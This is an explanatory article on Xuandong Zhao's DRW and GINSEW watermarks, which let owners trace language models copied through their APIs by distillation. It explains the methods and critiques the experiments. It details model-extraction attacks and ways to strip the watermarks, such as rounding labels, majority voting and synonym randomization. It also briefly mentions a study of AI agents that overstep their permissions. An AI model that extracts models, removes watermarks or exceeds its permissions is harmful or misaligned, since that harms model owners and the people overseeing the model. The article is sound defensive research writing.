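# Xuandong Zhao's Watermarks Against Distillation and Theft of Language Models

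## How can a language model be copied through its API, and why did Zhao choose to trace copies?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to classify passages or write new ones. Companies that own a strong model mostly keep it on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text and receive answers. The customer never receives the model itself, but someone who collects enough of its answers can train a second model on them to give much the same answers.

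The computer scientist Xuandong Zhao, working with Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang at UC Santa Barbara, published two methods that let an owner recognise such a copy. Both use a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows where something came from. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) introduced DRW, which marks the answers of classifiers. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) introduced GINSEW, which marks the output of models that write text.

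Zhao, who had come to Santa Barbara from Zhejiang University in 2019, was then a doctoral student advised by Wang and Li. Zhao's dissertation, *Empowering Responsible Use of Large Language Models* (2024), covers theft alongside the problems of detecting AI-written text and keeping a model from giving out sensitive information. Its plans for future work are watermarks that span text, images and sound, tests that attack a model to find its dangers, and privacy, but they do not continue the work on theft.

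The profile page *Xuandong Zhao* at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Zhao as a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley with Dawn Song, who sat on Zhao's dissertation committee. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026), which Zhao co-wrote, still lists him at Berkeley. The paper tests whether AI agents overstep their permissions on the way to a correct answer.

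### Copying by asking questions

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Most distillation is legitimate. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) traces the method to 2006, when it was called "model compression" and was used to compress a large group of models into a single small one. Zhao also used distillation for compression, in a 2022 paper on shrinking sentence representations for search.

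Model extraction is distilling a model without its owner's permission, using only answers obtained through its API. The owner's model is called the victim model, and the copy is called the extracted model.

Suppose the victim model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The copyist first collects reviews or makes some up. The reviews don't need labels, so the copyist avoids labelling by hand, which is the slow and costly part of building a classifier. The copyist then sends the reviews to the API and stores the label it returns for each one. Finally, the copyist trains a separate model on the labelled reviews and can offer it as a rival service at a lower price.

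The API may return a soft label, which gives a probability for every class (80% positive, 20% negative), or a hard label, which names only one class ("positive"). The student learns more per query from soft labels. If it currently rates a review 60% positive, a soft label of 80% moves it towards 80%, where the training penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another) reaches zero. A single hard label of "positive" moves it towards 100% and omits the victim model's uncertainty about that review. Many hard labels together can recover some of this information. If the API draws them at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one in five such reviews will be labelled negative, and a student trained on many of them will also move towards 80%.

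Someone copying a text-generating model through its API usually gets only its text. They then train a student model on whole outputs, such as translations or story endings, as if a person had written them. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation.

None of this looks odd to the owner, because a cinema chain with fifty thousand reviews to sort would send the same queries. Passwords and payment checks confirm that the sender is a customer, but the copyist is one too. Zhao and colleagues note in the DRW paper that such checks keep clients from copying the model's files directly but do nothing against distillation.

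### How cheap is it?

The introduction to the GINSEW paper reports that a Stanford group claimed to have distilled ChatGPT for just $600 in API calls. Zhao's dissertation repeated the figure a year later.

The Stanford group's own account differs in important ways. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, to expand them into 52,000. The API bill was less than $500. Training on the result took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100, so the $600 covers both. They started from LLaMA 7B, which Meta had already trained on a large amount of text. The $600 therefore covered teaching the model to follow instructions, but not the earlier training that gave it its command of language.

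How good was the copy? In a blind comparison Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89, which is a tie, but the judges were the five student authors, and Taori and colleagues themselves warn that the test may be limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made things up often, even by the standard of text-davinci-003. So the example supports a smaller claim than the one in the GINSEW paper: given a decent open model to start from, a few hundred dollars bought a passable imitation of a commercial one's manner of answering. That is still uncomfortable for the seller, whose terms of use forbade building competing models from its output. (The Stanford group cited those terms when it barred commercial use of Alpaca.)

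Zhao and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason, from a machine learning textbook, to expect that copying a model takes relatively few examples. Let *e* be the excess error, the share of wrong answers beyond what the best model of the chosen type would give. Learning to within *e* takes on the order of 1/*e*² examples from raw data, but only 1/*e* with a teacher's labels. For an excess error of 1%, that is on the order of 10,000 examples versus 100.

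The gap arises because raw data are messy. Even the best available model gets some of them wrong, so the learner has to compare error *rates*. Telling a 10% rate from an 11% rate takes a large sample, just as it takes many tosses to tell a slightly bent coin from a fair one. But if some version of the student agrees with the teacher on every input, a single disagreement is enough to rule out a candidate, and a candidate that disagrees on 1% of inputs will usually do so within a few hundred.

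The 100-fold saving shrinks a little on closer inspection. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, give the fuller bounds, in which *d* measures how flexible the model type is and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure:

- from raw data, (1/*e*²) × (*d* + ln(1/*δ*))
- from labels that some model of the type fits perfectly, (1/*e*) × (*d* ln(1/*e*) + ln(1/*δ*))

If *d* = 1,000, *e* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, learning from raw data takes about 10 million examples, while learning from a teacher's labels takes about 460,000, roughly 22 times fewer. These estimates leave out constant factors, which the theory does not specify.

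The guarantee of 1/*e* assumes that the student can represent the teacher, which learning theorists call realizability. A small student may well be unable to represent a large teacher. The guarantee also doesn't apply when a model picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, as language models commonly do, because the same question can then get two different answers and no fixed rule reproduces both.

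Boix-Adserà proves a stronger result for cases where the student can match the teacher perfectly. About ln(1/*δ*)/*e* examples are then enough, however complicated the models are, which comes to some 300 in the example above. But the theorem assumes the distiller knows the teacher's full inner workings, which an API customer never sees. Where the student cannot match the teacher perfectly, the number of examples needed can be far higher, and for some pairs of model types no finite number is enough.

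Copying may also take fewer examples than the 1/*e*² figure suggests, since Balcan and Haghtalab remark that everyday learning tasks rarely resemble the worst case behind it. The theory makes cheap copying plausible, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of copying a particular model. Alpaca is better evidence of that cost, despite its caveats.

### What cheap copying would do to prices

The GINSEW paper gives an economic reason why copying matters to people other than the model's owner. If an API sells at a fair price, a competitor can use it as a shortcut to a comparable model and drive the original developer out of the market. Owners who foresee this will raise fees far above the cost of the service, until distillation is no longer profitable. Businesses with valuable applications may accept these fees, but researchers and charities cannot afford them. Governments could fund public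 models, but then anyone could distill those for profit or military use.

Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost about a cent each. Fees would have to rise to about $96 per example for the same set to cost $5 million, and at that price hardly any honest customers would stay.

The same calculation also weakens the prediction. If an owner with competitors set such a price, honest customers would move to another API, and so would the copyist. The argument works best for a seller with no close competitor, but it does explain why Zhao and colleagues wanted a deterrent other than price.

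### Why trace copies and not prevent them?

Preventing copying would be better than tracing it, but no one knows how. Zhao and colleagues say prevention appears to be a "mission impossible", because the answers customers pay for already contain the information needed to replicate the service. An owner could make the answers worse, but honest customers would get the worse answers too. The owner also can't refuse service only to copyists, because they can behave exactly like ordinary users.

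The two papers therefore aim to make copies recognisable rather than prevent them. The owner adds a watermark to the model's answers. If a competitor's product later looks suspicious, the owner or a neutral arbitrator (the GINSEW paper suggests law enforcement) tests it for the watermark. The DRW paper describes the result as legal evidence of ownership. The dissertation's abstract more loosely describes the techniques as "designed to prevent model-stealing attacks", but they can prevent copying only by deterring people who fear getting caught.

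Tracing depends on the assumption that a student model that learns the victim model's answers well should also learn the watermark, while one that fails to learn it should perform noticeably worse. If that holds, tracing works on the copies that matter most. The assumption needs to be tested empirically, and a copyist who knows about the watermark has every reason to look for a way around it.

### Three things called a watermark

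The word causes some confusion here, because researchers use it for at least three things.

The oldest of these methods protects the model with a mark that stays in the file if someone steals it. The owner either writes a code into the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, or trains the model to give prearranged answers to secret trigger inputs, such as random labels for random images.

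Distillation removes such marks almost as a side effect. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) tested the existing methods on image classifiers in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*. In one test they hid a code in the last digits of the weights of a model that recognizes handwritten numerals. They could recover the whole code before distillation but none of it afterwards, while the student recognized numerals as well as its teacher, at 98% accuracy. Distillation also removed the marks made by the other methods they tried.

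Yang and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A large network has spare capacity, and the mark sits in the spare part, which has almost nothing to do with reading numerals. The student has its own weights and learns only what it needs to match the teacher's answers on ordinary inputs. A trigger set also fails, because a copyist who sends only ordinary images never sends a trigger, so the student is never trained on the odd answers.

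Distillation doesn't always remove the mark, however. The same researchers developed a countermeasure that builds the mark into the model's predictions on ordinary images. On one dataset, 30% of the mark survived distillation, but the countermeasure reduced accuracy by 2%.

Other watermarks identify AI-written text. They let the owner test whether an essay or a news item came from the model, using only the passage itself. Alpaca's public demonstration included one so that others could tell, with some probability, whether Alpaca had written a text. Zhao designed two more, Unigram-Watermark and PF-Watermark, which are the subject of the first part of the dissertation. An owner who suspects that a rival's product is a copy has a different problem, because they need to test a model instead of a piece of writing.

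DRW and GINSEW belong to a third group, watermarks meant to survive distillation. Such a watermark has to be in the answers to ordinary questions, because the student is trained only on those. Alpaca shows how a student can inherit a pattern even without a watermark. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because it was trained on short answers from text-davinci-003. A watermark meant to survive distillation is also a pattern in the answers, but it has to be subtle enough that customers don't notice it and unusual enough that another model wouldn't have it by chance.

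Others had tried to trace copies before GINSEW. One method for text-generating models replaced certain words with chosen synonyms, so that a copy would favor the same synonyms. But anyone who suspects this can remove the preference by randomly swapping synonyms before training. CosWM, a method for image classifiers, adds a faint wave to the probabilities that the model reports. Zhao and colleagues took the wave from CosWM, and the difficulty was making it work on words.

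## How does Distillation-Resistant Watermarking mark a classifier, and does it catch copies?

CosWM makes a classifier's confidence rise and fall in a regular pattern that only the owner can see. In *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022) treat an image as a long list of pixel values. The owner draws a secret list of random numbers of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get one number per image. The owner then adjusts the probability of one chosen class by a small amount that follows a cosine wave as that number grows, so images with similar numbers get nearly the same adjustment.

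The wave was meant to survive even if someone averages the answers of several models before training a copy on them. Averaging one marked model with seven unmarked ones shrinks the wave to an eighth of its height but does not change its frequency. The owner then needs more answers to find it. Charette and colleagues reliably detected the mark with about 100 answers from a copy of a single model and 1,000 from a copy of eight.

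The first step doesn't work for text because token IDs, unlike pixel values, aren't quantities. They only identify tokens, so token 2,000 is not twice token 1,000 in any useful sense. DRW therefore needed another way to map an input to a position on the wave. Zhao and colleagues also wanted to mark a finished model without retraining it (CosWM trains the classifier with the wave in place), and to cover APIs that return only hard labels.

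### Turning a word into a number

The secret key in DRW has five parts:

- the target class, whose probability carries the wave
- the frequency of the wave, *f*
- the token matrix, which holds a row of *n* random numbers for every token in the vocabulary
- the phase vector, *n* random numbers that fix where each token falls on the wave
- the selection vector, *n* more random numbers that decide which tokens get the mark at all

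A hash function turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. DRW's hash function multiplies each entry in the token's row of the matrix by the matching entry in the phase vector, then adds up the products. The matrix entries come from a standard bell curve and the vector entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each product has mean 0 and variance 1/3. For large *n*, the sum follows a bell curve with variance *n*/3. The function then replaces the sum with its percentile on that curve, so a sum in the middle becomes 0.5 and one a standard deviation above the middle becomes 0.84. The resulting hash value, *g*, lies between 0 and 1, and the tokens of the vocabulary are spread evenly over that range.

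When the model tags individual words, the hash uses the token being tagged. When it classifies whole sentences, the hash uses only the second token, so all reviews with the same second token get the same shift. The student therefore only has to learn that reviews with one second token get slightly more negative scores than reviews with another.

### Changing the probabilities

The height of the wave for a given input is *z* = cos(*f* × *g*), which lies between −1 and 1. Zhao and colleagues set *f* to 16 in their experiments, which gives about two and a half full cycles as *g* runs from 0 to 1. If *p* is the model's original probability for a class, *m* is the number of classes and ε is the watermark level, the API reports:

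- for the target class, (*p* + ε(1 + *z*)) / (1 + 2ε)
- for every other class, (*p* + ε(1 − *z*)/(*m* − 1)) / (1 + 2ε)

Dividing by 1 + 2ε keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1. Suppose there are two classes, the target class has probability 0.9, and ε is 0.2. For the target class, the API reports 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, at the bottom of the wave and 1.3/1.4, or about 0.93, at the top. The other class falls from about 0.36 to 0.07 as the target class rises. *Watermarking for Large Language Models*, a tutorial from Li's research group, shows a sentence whose "positive" probability moves from 0.9 to 0.85. With ε at 0.2, that would be a little less than halfway from the middle of the wave to its top.

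These changes matter to a customer who uses the probabilities themselves, but not to one who only wants the likelier class, because 0.64 and 0.93 both mean "positive". An API that returns hard labels draws each label at random according to the changed probabilities. In the example, it returns "positive" between 64% and 93% of the time, depending on the second token, so the wave still appears when many labels are averaged.

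To limit the damage from watermarking, DRW uses the selection vector to compute a second hash and marks an input only if that hash is at most τ, the selection ratio. With τ = 0.5, half the vocabulary gets the mark and the API answers normally for the rest.

### Finding the wave in a suspect model

To test a suspect model, the owner assembles a probing dataset, which needs no labels and can be the queries that a particular customer sent. The owner feeds these inputs to the model, records the probability it assigns to the target class for each one, and orders the results by hash value. If the model is a copy, these probabilities should rise and fall in a wave.

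Real outputs are noisy, so the owner needs a measure of how wavelike they are. An ordinary Fourier transform is designed for evenly spaced measurements, but the hash values are unevenly spaced. The Lomb-Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy, handles uneven spacing. As Charette and colleagues describe it, the method takes one candidate frequency at a time and finds the wave of that frequency that best fits the points. The power at that frequency is half the difference between the squared error of the best flat line and the squared error of the wave. If the wave fits hardly better than the flat line, the power is near zero. The secret frequency should stand out as a peak.

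The signal-to-noise ratio, P_snr, measures the strength of this peak. It is the average power in a narrow window around the secret frequency, divided by the average power at all other frequencies up to a chosen maximum.

The wave can't be seen without the key, even by someone who knows its frequency. A different phase vector gives every token a different hash value, so tokens that were neighbors on the wave are scattered across the whole range, and their highs and lows mix at random. When Zhao and colleagues checked a marked model and its copy with a wrong key, they saw only noise in both. A copyist therefore can't check whether a mark is present, and an owner can give each customer a separate key and learn which of them made the copy.

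### What accuracy does the owner give up?

Zhao and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the marked API's accuracy (Theorem 1). The theorem covers classification with two classes and assumes that the victim model is calibrated, so that 70% of the reviews it rates 70% positive really are positive. Both bounds hold on average over random choices of the phase vector, so a particular key could give lower accuracy than the bounds.

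The first bound applies when customers get soft labels and choose the more likely class. Accuracy then falls by at most τ × (0.5 + ε) × the share of inputs whose original probability lies within ε of 0.5.

Only inputs with *p* within ε of 0.5 can flip, because the API reports more than 0.5 for the target class exactly when *p* + ε*z* is more than 0.5, and ε*z* always lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.2, an input at 0.9 cannot flip because *p* + ε*z* is at least 0.7. An input at 0.6 flips when *z* is below −0.5, which is a third of each cycle. If 5% of inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and τ is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.5 × 0.7 × 5%, or 1.75 percentage points.

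The true loss should be smaller, since the proof counts every such input as wrong. Flipping the label of an input predicted at 0.6 replaces a label that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 40% of the time, so expected accuracy on that input falls by 20 points, not 60. For a calibrated model with ε = 0.2, no flip can lower it by more than 40 points, so the overall loss in this example is at most 1 point.

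The second bound covers hard labels. The accuracy is at least (1 − τ) times the victim model's accuracy, plus τ/(1 + 2ε) times the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is the chance that a randomly drawn label agrees with the truth. For an input with *p* = 0.9, that chance is 82%, compared with 90% for always giving the likelier label, so drawing labels at random lowers accuracy even before the wave is added. With ε = 0.2, τ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 for every input, the bound guarantees only 74% accuracy, although the formula implies about 81% on average. The owner can make the loss as small as they like by lowering τ.

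### Does it catch copies?

Zhao and colleagues tested DRW on four tasks using BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they trained further for each task. In SST-2, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in MRPC, it predicts whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. In the other two tasks, it labels each word in Reuters news articles. Part-of-speech tagging uses 47 grammatical classes, and named entity recognition uses 9 classes to pick out names of people, places and the like.

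In these tests, the copyist queried the victim model with half of the task's training data and trained a new BERT on the answers. This assumption is generous, since a real copyist would seldom have such well-matched text. Each task had 10 copies of the marked model and 20 innocent models. Ten of the innocent models were trained on the true labels, and the other ten on answers from the victim model without its watermark. The second ten are a good control because DRW would flag them too if it only detected a general likeness to the victim model.

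DRW reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 100% on all four tasks, with both soft and hard labels, so every marked copy ranked above every innocent model. Innocent models had a P_snr of at most 4.8, while copies had at least 16. In single examples on named entity recognition, the peak also appeared when the copyist trained a different model, RoBERTa, and when the owner probed with text the copyist had never used.

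The baseline did worse on part-of-speech tagging, with mAP of 48% to 54%, and on named entity recognition, with 40% to 84%, but it also reached 100% on the two sentence tasks. It was a modified version of DeepJudge, which compares two models' behavior without a watermark. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original for images and audio. It measures similarity in six ways on specially chosen test cases and combines the results by vote, but four of the six measures need access to the suspect model's internals. Zhao and colleagues kept only the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ.

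That is a weak baseline, and the test was also unfair to it. Half of the "innocent" models were copies of an unwatermarked version of the same victim model, so a similarity test that correctly identified them as copies would be scored as making a mistake. The comparison shows that DRW can tell marked copies from unmarked ones, which a similarity test can't be expected to do, but it is weak evidence that DRW finds copies better than DeepJudge.

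### How strong does the mark have to be?

On named entity recognition, Zhao and colleagues varied ε from 0.02 to 0.2 and found that detection was imperfect below 0.12. On SST-2, they raised ε as high as 0.7, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. With soft labels, most of that loss came after ε passed 0.5. This fits Theorem 1, because above that value every predicted probability is within ε of 0.5, so any prediction can flip.

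Raising τ on MRPC strengthened the signal in the copy but lowered the API's accuracy, so Zhao and his coauthors settled on 0.5 as a reasonable compromise. The signal also depended on the target class. In part-of-speech tagging, it was strongest for singular proper nouns, which make up 14% of all words. Determiners hardly worked because there are only a few of them ("the", "a"), which gives too few points to trace a wave.

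An independent test of CosWM suggests that weak marks may not survive distillation. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a 100-class image dataset at ε = 0.05. The detector recognized nine of ten marked models but none of the students distilled from them, whose average P_snr was about 1. The students also learned from true labels, which dilutes the wave, and Karim and colleagues caution that the mark was already hard to detect in some of the teachers. They didn't test DRW, whose experiments used a wave four times as strong and far fewer classes. But 0.05 is well within the range where DRW also had trouble, so its perfect scores at 0.2 may not hold for fainter marks.

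False alarms matter a lot if P_snr is to serve as legal evidence. Karim and colleagues point out that the usual threshold for P_snr has no known error rate. They add that if ten clean models produce no false alarms, one can only conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 26%. For the 20 innocent models in each DRW task, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 14%.

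The owner could limit false accusations by computing P_snr for the suspect with the real key and with 1,999 new random keys, then accusing only if at most one random key scores as high as the real one. This test would mistake an innocent model for a copy about once in a thousand times. It needs no further queries because the owner can reuse the same answers for every key, and DRW's design seems to allow it.

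### Soft labels lose the mark, and hard labels cost accuracy

The table shows accuracy for SST-2 and MRPC. For the other two tasks, it shows the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels. The API columns show the scores customers get from the watermarked model.

| Task | Victim model | API, soft labels | API, hard labels | Copy from soft labels | Copy from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
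| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| MRPC | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| Named entity recognition | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 87.4 |

With soft labels, the watermark barely harms the classifier's performance, but it's easy to remove. A copyist can round each answer to the likelier class before training. In the earlier example, 0.64 and 0.93 both become "positive", and the wave survives only in the few inputs with scores near 0.5, so the 100% detection with soft labels holds only for a copyist who doesn't round. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend hard labels for real use.

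Hard labels cut the API's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.8% to 88.4%, while the copy trained on those labels reached 91.3%. Honest customers would get less accurate answers than the thief, because the random errors in single answers largely average out over a whole training set. The copy also beat the API by a small margin on MRPC, but not on the tagging tasks.

Hard labels may not be safe from rounding either. If the API draws a new label each time, a copyist can send the same review ten times and keep the majority answer. This takes more queries but again removes most of the wave. The owner could prevent this by always giving the same label for the same input, but Zhao and colleagues don't discuss it.

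The tagging scores are better than the formula predicts. When the model is nearly certain of a word's tag, and that tag isn't the target class, marking at ε = 0.2 lowers the tag's probability from about 1 to about 0.71. A tag drawn at random from the marked probabilities would then be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If half the words in a text carry the mark, about one tag in seven should be wrong, yet the score for part-of-speech tagging fell by only 0.4. Perhaps the experiments marked only the words that the model already placed in the target class. That would also explain why a common target class gave a stronger signal, but neither the paper nor Zhao's dissertation mentions this.

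Zhao and colleagues also note that DRW may fail if the copyist makes only a few queries, since the student then sees too few points to learn the wave, and that it works badly when the marked answers are only a small part of the copy's training data. Charette and colleagues tested a mild case of the second problem with CosWM by giving true labels the same weight as the teachers' answers. They could still identify students trained on the averaged answers of up to four models, but with eight they had to strengthen the wave and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

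## How does GINSEW mark a model that writes text, and does it catch copies?

DRW shifts the probability of one target class, but a model that writes text has no such class. It translates a sentence by choosing perhaps twenty or thirty tokens in sequence, each from thousands of options, and the customer usually sees only the chosen words. The watermark therefore has to be detectable in the choice of words without spoiling the sentence.

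### Marking text with synonyms

An earlier method, described by He, Xu and colleagues in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021), changed words after the model had written them. It took the most frequent adjectives in the training data and looked up rarely used synonyms for each. A secret hash function picked one word from each set, and the API used that word wherever the original adjective came up, so every "great" might become "outstanding". One copy learned this substitution so well that it wrote "a outstanding deal of individual variability".

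To test a suspect model, the owner counts how often it uses the chosen words, as a share of all the words it uses from the sets. With two synonyms per adjective, that share should be about a third for a model that isn't a copy. For a copy of a translation model it was 92%, and He and colleagues put the probability of getting that result by chance below 10⁻⁸. They needed only 200 test sentences, and could still detect the mark when just 10% of the copy's training data came from the API. They also argued that a judge can follow a count of words, and a count is easier to explain than a peak in a periodogram.

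A year later, several of the same researchers found a weakness. In *CATER*, He, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed that the replaced words and their substitutes stood out when word frequencies in marked text were compared with those in five million ordinary sentences from the web. Their new method, CATER, uses grammar to decide when to replace a word. For example, it may change "region" to "area" after a pronoun but not after "the". The owner picks the rules so that each word's overall frequency stays about the same.

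A rule can also depend on several neighboring words. With 36 parts of speech and three neighbors, there are 46,656 possible contexts, most of them rare. A word that appears only once or twice in a rare context will often look as if a rule determined it, so the few real rules are hard to tell from the many false ones. But hiding the rules this way weakens the mark. On one translation task, the probability of a copy's result arising by chance rose from below 10⁻¹⁰ with plain synonyms to below 10⁻⁷ with CATER. CATER also needs more than half of the copyist's data to carry the mark.

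Randomly swapping synonyms should also disturb CATER's mark, whatever the rules are, but He and colleagues expected that changing every possible mark this way would badly damage the copy.

### Two groups of words

GINSEW (short for "generative invisible sequence watermarking") changes the probabilities before the model picks a word. It works in six steps:

1. The owner splits the vocabulary at random into two groups of equal size and keeps the split secret.
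2. Each time the model is about to write a token, GINSEW adds up the probabilities in each group. Call the sums *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. Together they make 1.
3. As in DRW, the secret key and the second token of the customer's input set the height of the wave, *z*, between −1 and 1.
4. The first sum becomes (*Q*₁ + ε(1 + *z*)) / (1 + 2ε), and the second becomes (*Q*₂ + ε(1 − *z*)) / (1 + 2ε).
5. GINSEW multiplies each token's probability by the new sum of its group divided by the old one.
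6. The model chooses its next token from the new probabilities.

Step 4 is DRW's formula for two classes, with the first group as the target class. Because *z* depends only on the input, the watermark uses the same value of *z* throughout the answer.

The tutorial *Watermarking for Large Language Models* illustrates the method with the phrase "Santa Barbara has nice ___", where "weather" belongs to the first group and "beach" to the second. Suppose the model gives "weather" a probability of 0.4 and "beach" 0.3, and each group's probabilities total 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the first group's total moves between 0.36 at the bottom of the wave and 0.64 at the top. At the top, "weather" has 0.51 and "beach" 0.21. At the bottom, "weather" drops to 0.29 and "beach" rises to 0.39, so "beach" becomes more likely than "weather". The ranking of words within a group never changes, because GINSEW multiplies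 their probabilities by the same number.

A reader would not notice most of these changes. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, "life is not about things" becomes "life isn't about things", and "first of all" becomes "first". The owner doesn't have to retrain the model, because Zhao and colleagues published the code as an add-on that adjusts a finished model's scores just before it picks a token.

### When the model is sure of the next word

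The formula distorts the probabilities more when the model strongly favors one group of words. Suppose the other group has a probability of only 0.05. At the top of its wave, that rises to 0.45/1.4, or 0.32, and it averages 0.18 over a full cycle. If the model draws its words at random from these probabilities, a 20-word sentence with the same starting probabilities at every step would contain, on average, one word from the unlikely group without the watermark and three or four with it.

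Beam search avoids most of this damage. It keeps several of the most likely partial sentences and returns the best complete one, so a word whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.68 is usually still chosen. Zhao and colleagues used beam search by default. When they instead drew each word at random from the five most likely, the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 34.2 to 31.5. They give no score for random drawing without the watermark, so how much of the drop the watermark caused is unknown.

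Drawing words at random also left a stronger mark in the copy, with a P_snr of 23.3 against 18.3 for beam search. This is probably because random draws reflect even small shifts in probability, while beam search changes a word only when the shift is large enough to change which text scores highest.

A month before GINSEW appeared, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a gentler rule in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their method uses the previous token to draw a new "green" list of words at every step, and multiplies the odds of a green word by a constant, about 7.4 in one of their tests. That raises a group of words with a total probability of 0.001 to 0.007, whereas GINSEW can raise it to 0.29. Anyone with the key can count green words to recognize AI-written text from as few as 25 tokens, while a model owner using GINSEW has to query a suspect model many times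 to check whether it is a copy.

Zhao's dissertation describes GINSEW as "one of the first" methods to watermark large language models directly during decoding, when a model chooses tokens step by step. The GINSEW experiments used much smaller models, built to translate text or write story endings.

### Reading the wave from a suspect model

Zhao and colleagues describe two detectors, one of which requires the suspect model's probabilities. To use it, the owner runs the suspect model on the probing dataset and records the total probability of the first group at every step of each answer. The owner then uses a Lomb-Scargle periodogram to look for the secret frequency, as in DRW.

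Before looking for the wave, the owner discards every step where the first group's total is at or below a threshold, 0.6 in the worked example. The total lies between 0.71 and 1, depending on the wave, when the marked model is almost certain of a word in the first group, and between 0 and 0.29 when it is almost certain of a word in the second. Jumps between these two ranges would hide the wave, so the owner keeps only the upper range.

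In the dissertation's worked example, a copy had a P_snr of 22.97 with the right key and 0.36 with a wrong one, while a model that wasn't a copy had 0.23. But a competitor's API would seldom return probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues assume that an arbitrator has full access to both models, which in practice would probably require a court order.

The other detector needs only the suspect model's text. It records 1 for each word in the first group and 0 for each word in the second, then runs the same periodogram. One copy of a translation model scored 8.35 on this test, above the threshold of 5 that Zhao and colleagues use for the probability detector. That is encouraging because an owner could run the test without anyone's permission, but it is a single result. They report no text-only scores for models that aren't copies, so nobody knows whether 5 is the right threshold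 here. The copy also drew its words at random, which a rival's product might not do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that detection takes a relatively large probing dataset, which an owner may not always be able to use.

### Does it catch copies?

Zhao and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks. In the first, models trained on the IWSLT14 dataset or the larger WMT14 translated German into English. In the second, models trained on ROCStories read the first four sentences of a short story and wrote the fifth. For each dataset and watermark, the researchers trained 20 copies on the marked answers, starting from different random weights, and compared them with 30 models trained on the original data instead.

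Without an attack, GINSEW and the 2021 synonym method both ranked every copy above every model that wasn't a copy. GINSEW reduced text quality slightly less. Its BLEU scores for translation were 34.2 on IWSLT14 and 30.6 on WMT14, compared with 34.6 and 30.8 for the unmarked model and 33.9 and 30.5 for the synonym method. On story endings, GINSEW scored 16.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real ending, compared with 16.5 for the unmarked model and 15.8 for the synonym method.

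These appear to be the copies' scores, since Zhao and colleagues report the same 34.2 and 16.1 for a copy in another test. They show that the victim model's quality falls as ε rises, but it is less clear how much quality an honest customer loses.

The table gives mAP before and after synonym randomization, the attack that replaces words with random synonyms. With 20 copies among 50 models, a random ranking would score about 44% on average.

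| Watermark | IWSLT14 | WMT14 | ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 synonym method | 100 → 63.1 | 100 → 62.3 | 100 → 59.6 |
| CATER | 76.4 → 68.5 | 78.3 → 63.1 | 83.2 → 64.2 |
| GINSEW | 100 → 87.7 | 100 → 86.9 | 100 → 93.2 |

After the attack, GINSEW leads CATER by 19 to 29 points, the improvement Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract, but most of that lead existed before the attack. On IWSLT14, GINSEW lost 12 points to the attack and CATER lost 8. The comparison with the 2021 method is clearer evidence that GINSEW resists the attack, because that method also started at 100% but lost 37 to 40 points.

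CATER's low starting score is puzzling because, in their own WMT14 test, He and colleagues had separated a copy from a clean model by several orders of magnitude. Zhao and colleagues say that CATER's conditional rules leave a faint signal, but they don't explain why the signal was so much fainter in their version than in He's.

The attack did little harm to the copies. Those trained on CATER's answers lost about one BLEU point, so He and colleagues were too optimistic when they expected random swaps to ruin a copy, at least with the 50 synonym pairs that Zhao and colleagues used.

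### Where the attack happened

A copyist could randomize synonyms either in the API's answers before training on them or in the finished copy's output. The introduction to the GINSEW paper suggests the first, since it refers to removing the watermark from the extracted model. Chapter 5 of Zhao's dissertation describes the second, in which the attacker trains the copy on the unaltered marked text, then swaps words in its output to fool the detector.

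GINSEW's results on the second version are hard to interpret. Changing the text after the copy has written it doesn't change the copy's probabilities, so the probability detector's score should have stayed at 100%. The scores fell, which would make sense if Zhao and colleagues used the text detector for this test or fed the swapped words back into the copy as it wrote. Neither the paper nor the dissertation specifies which detector they used.

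The first version is the more serious threat, because a copy can't learn a mark that isn't in its training data. Swapping 50 pairs of words before training would probably leave much of GINSEW's wave in place, since the wave runs through the whole vocabulary, but the dissertation doesn't describe an experiment that tests this.

### Which copies escape?

One experiment supports the assumption that good copies also learn the watermark. As Zhao and colleagues trained a copy for longer, its quality and its P_snr rose together.

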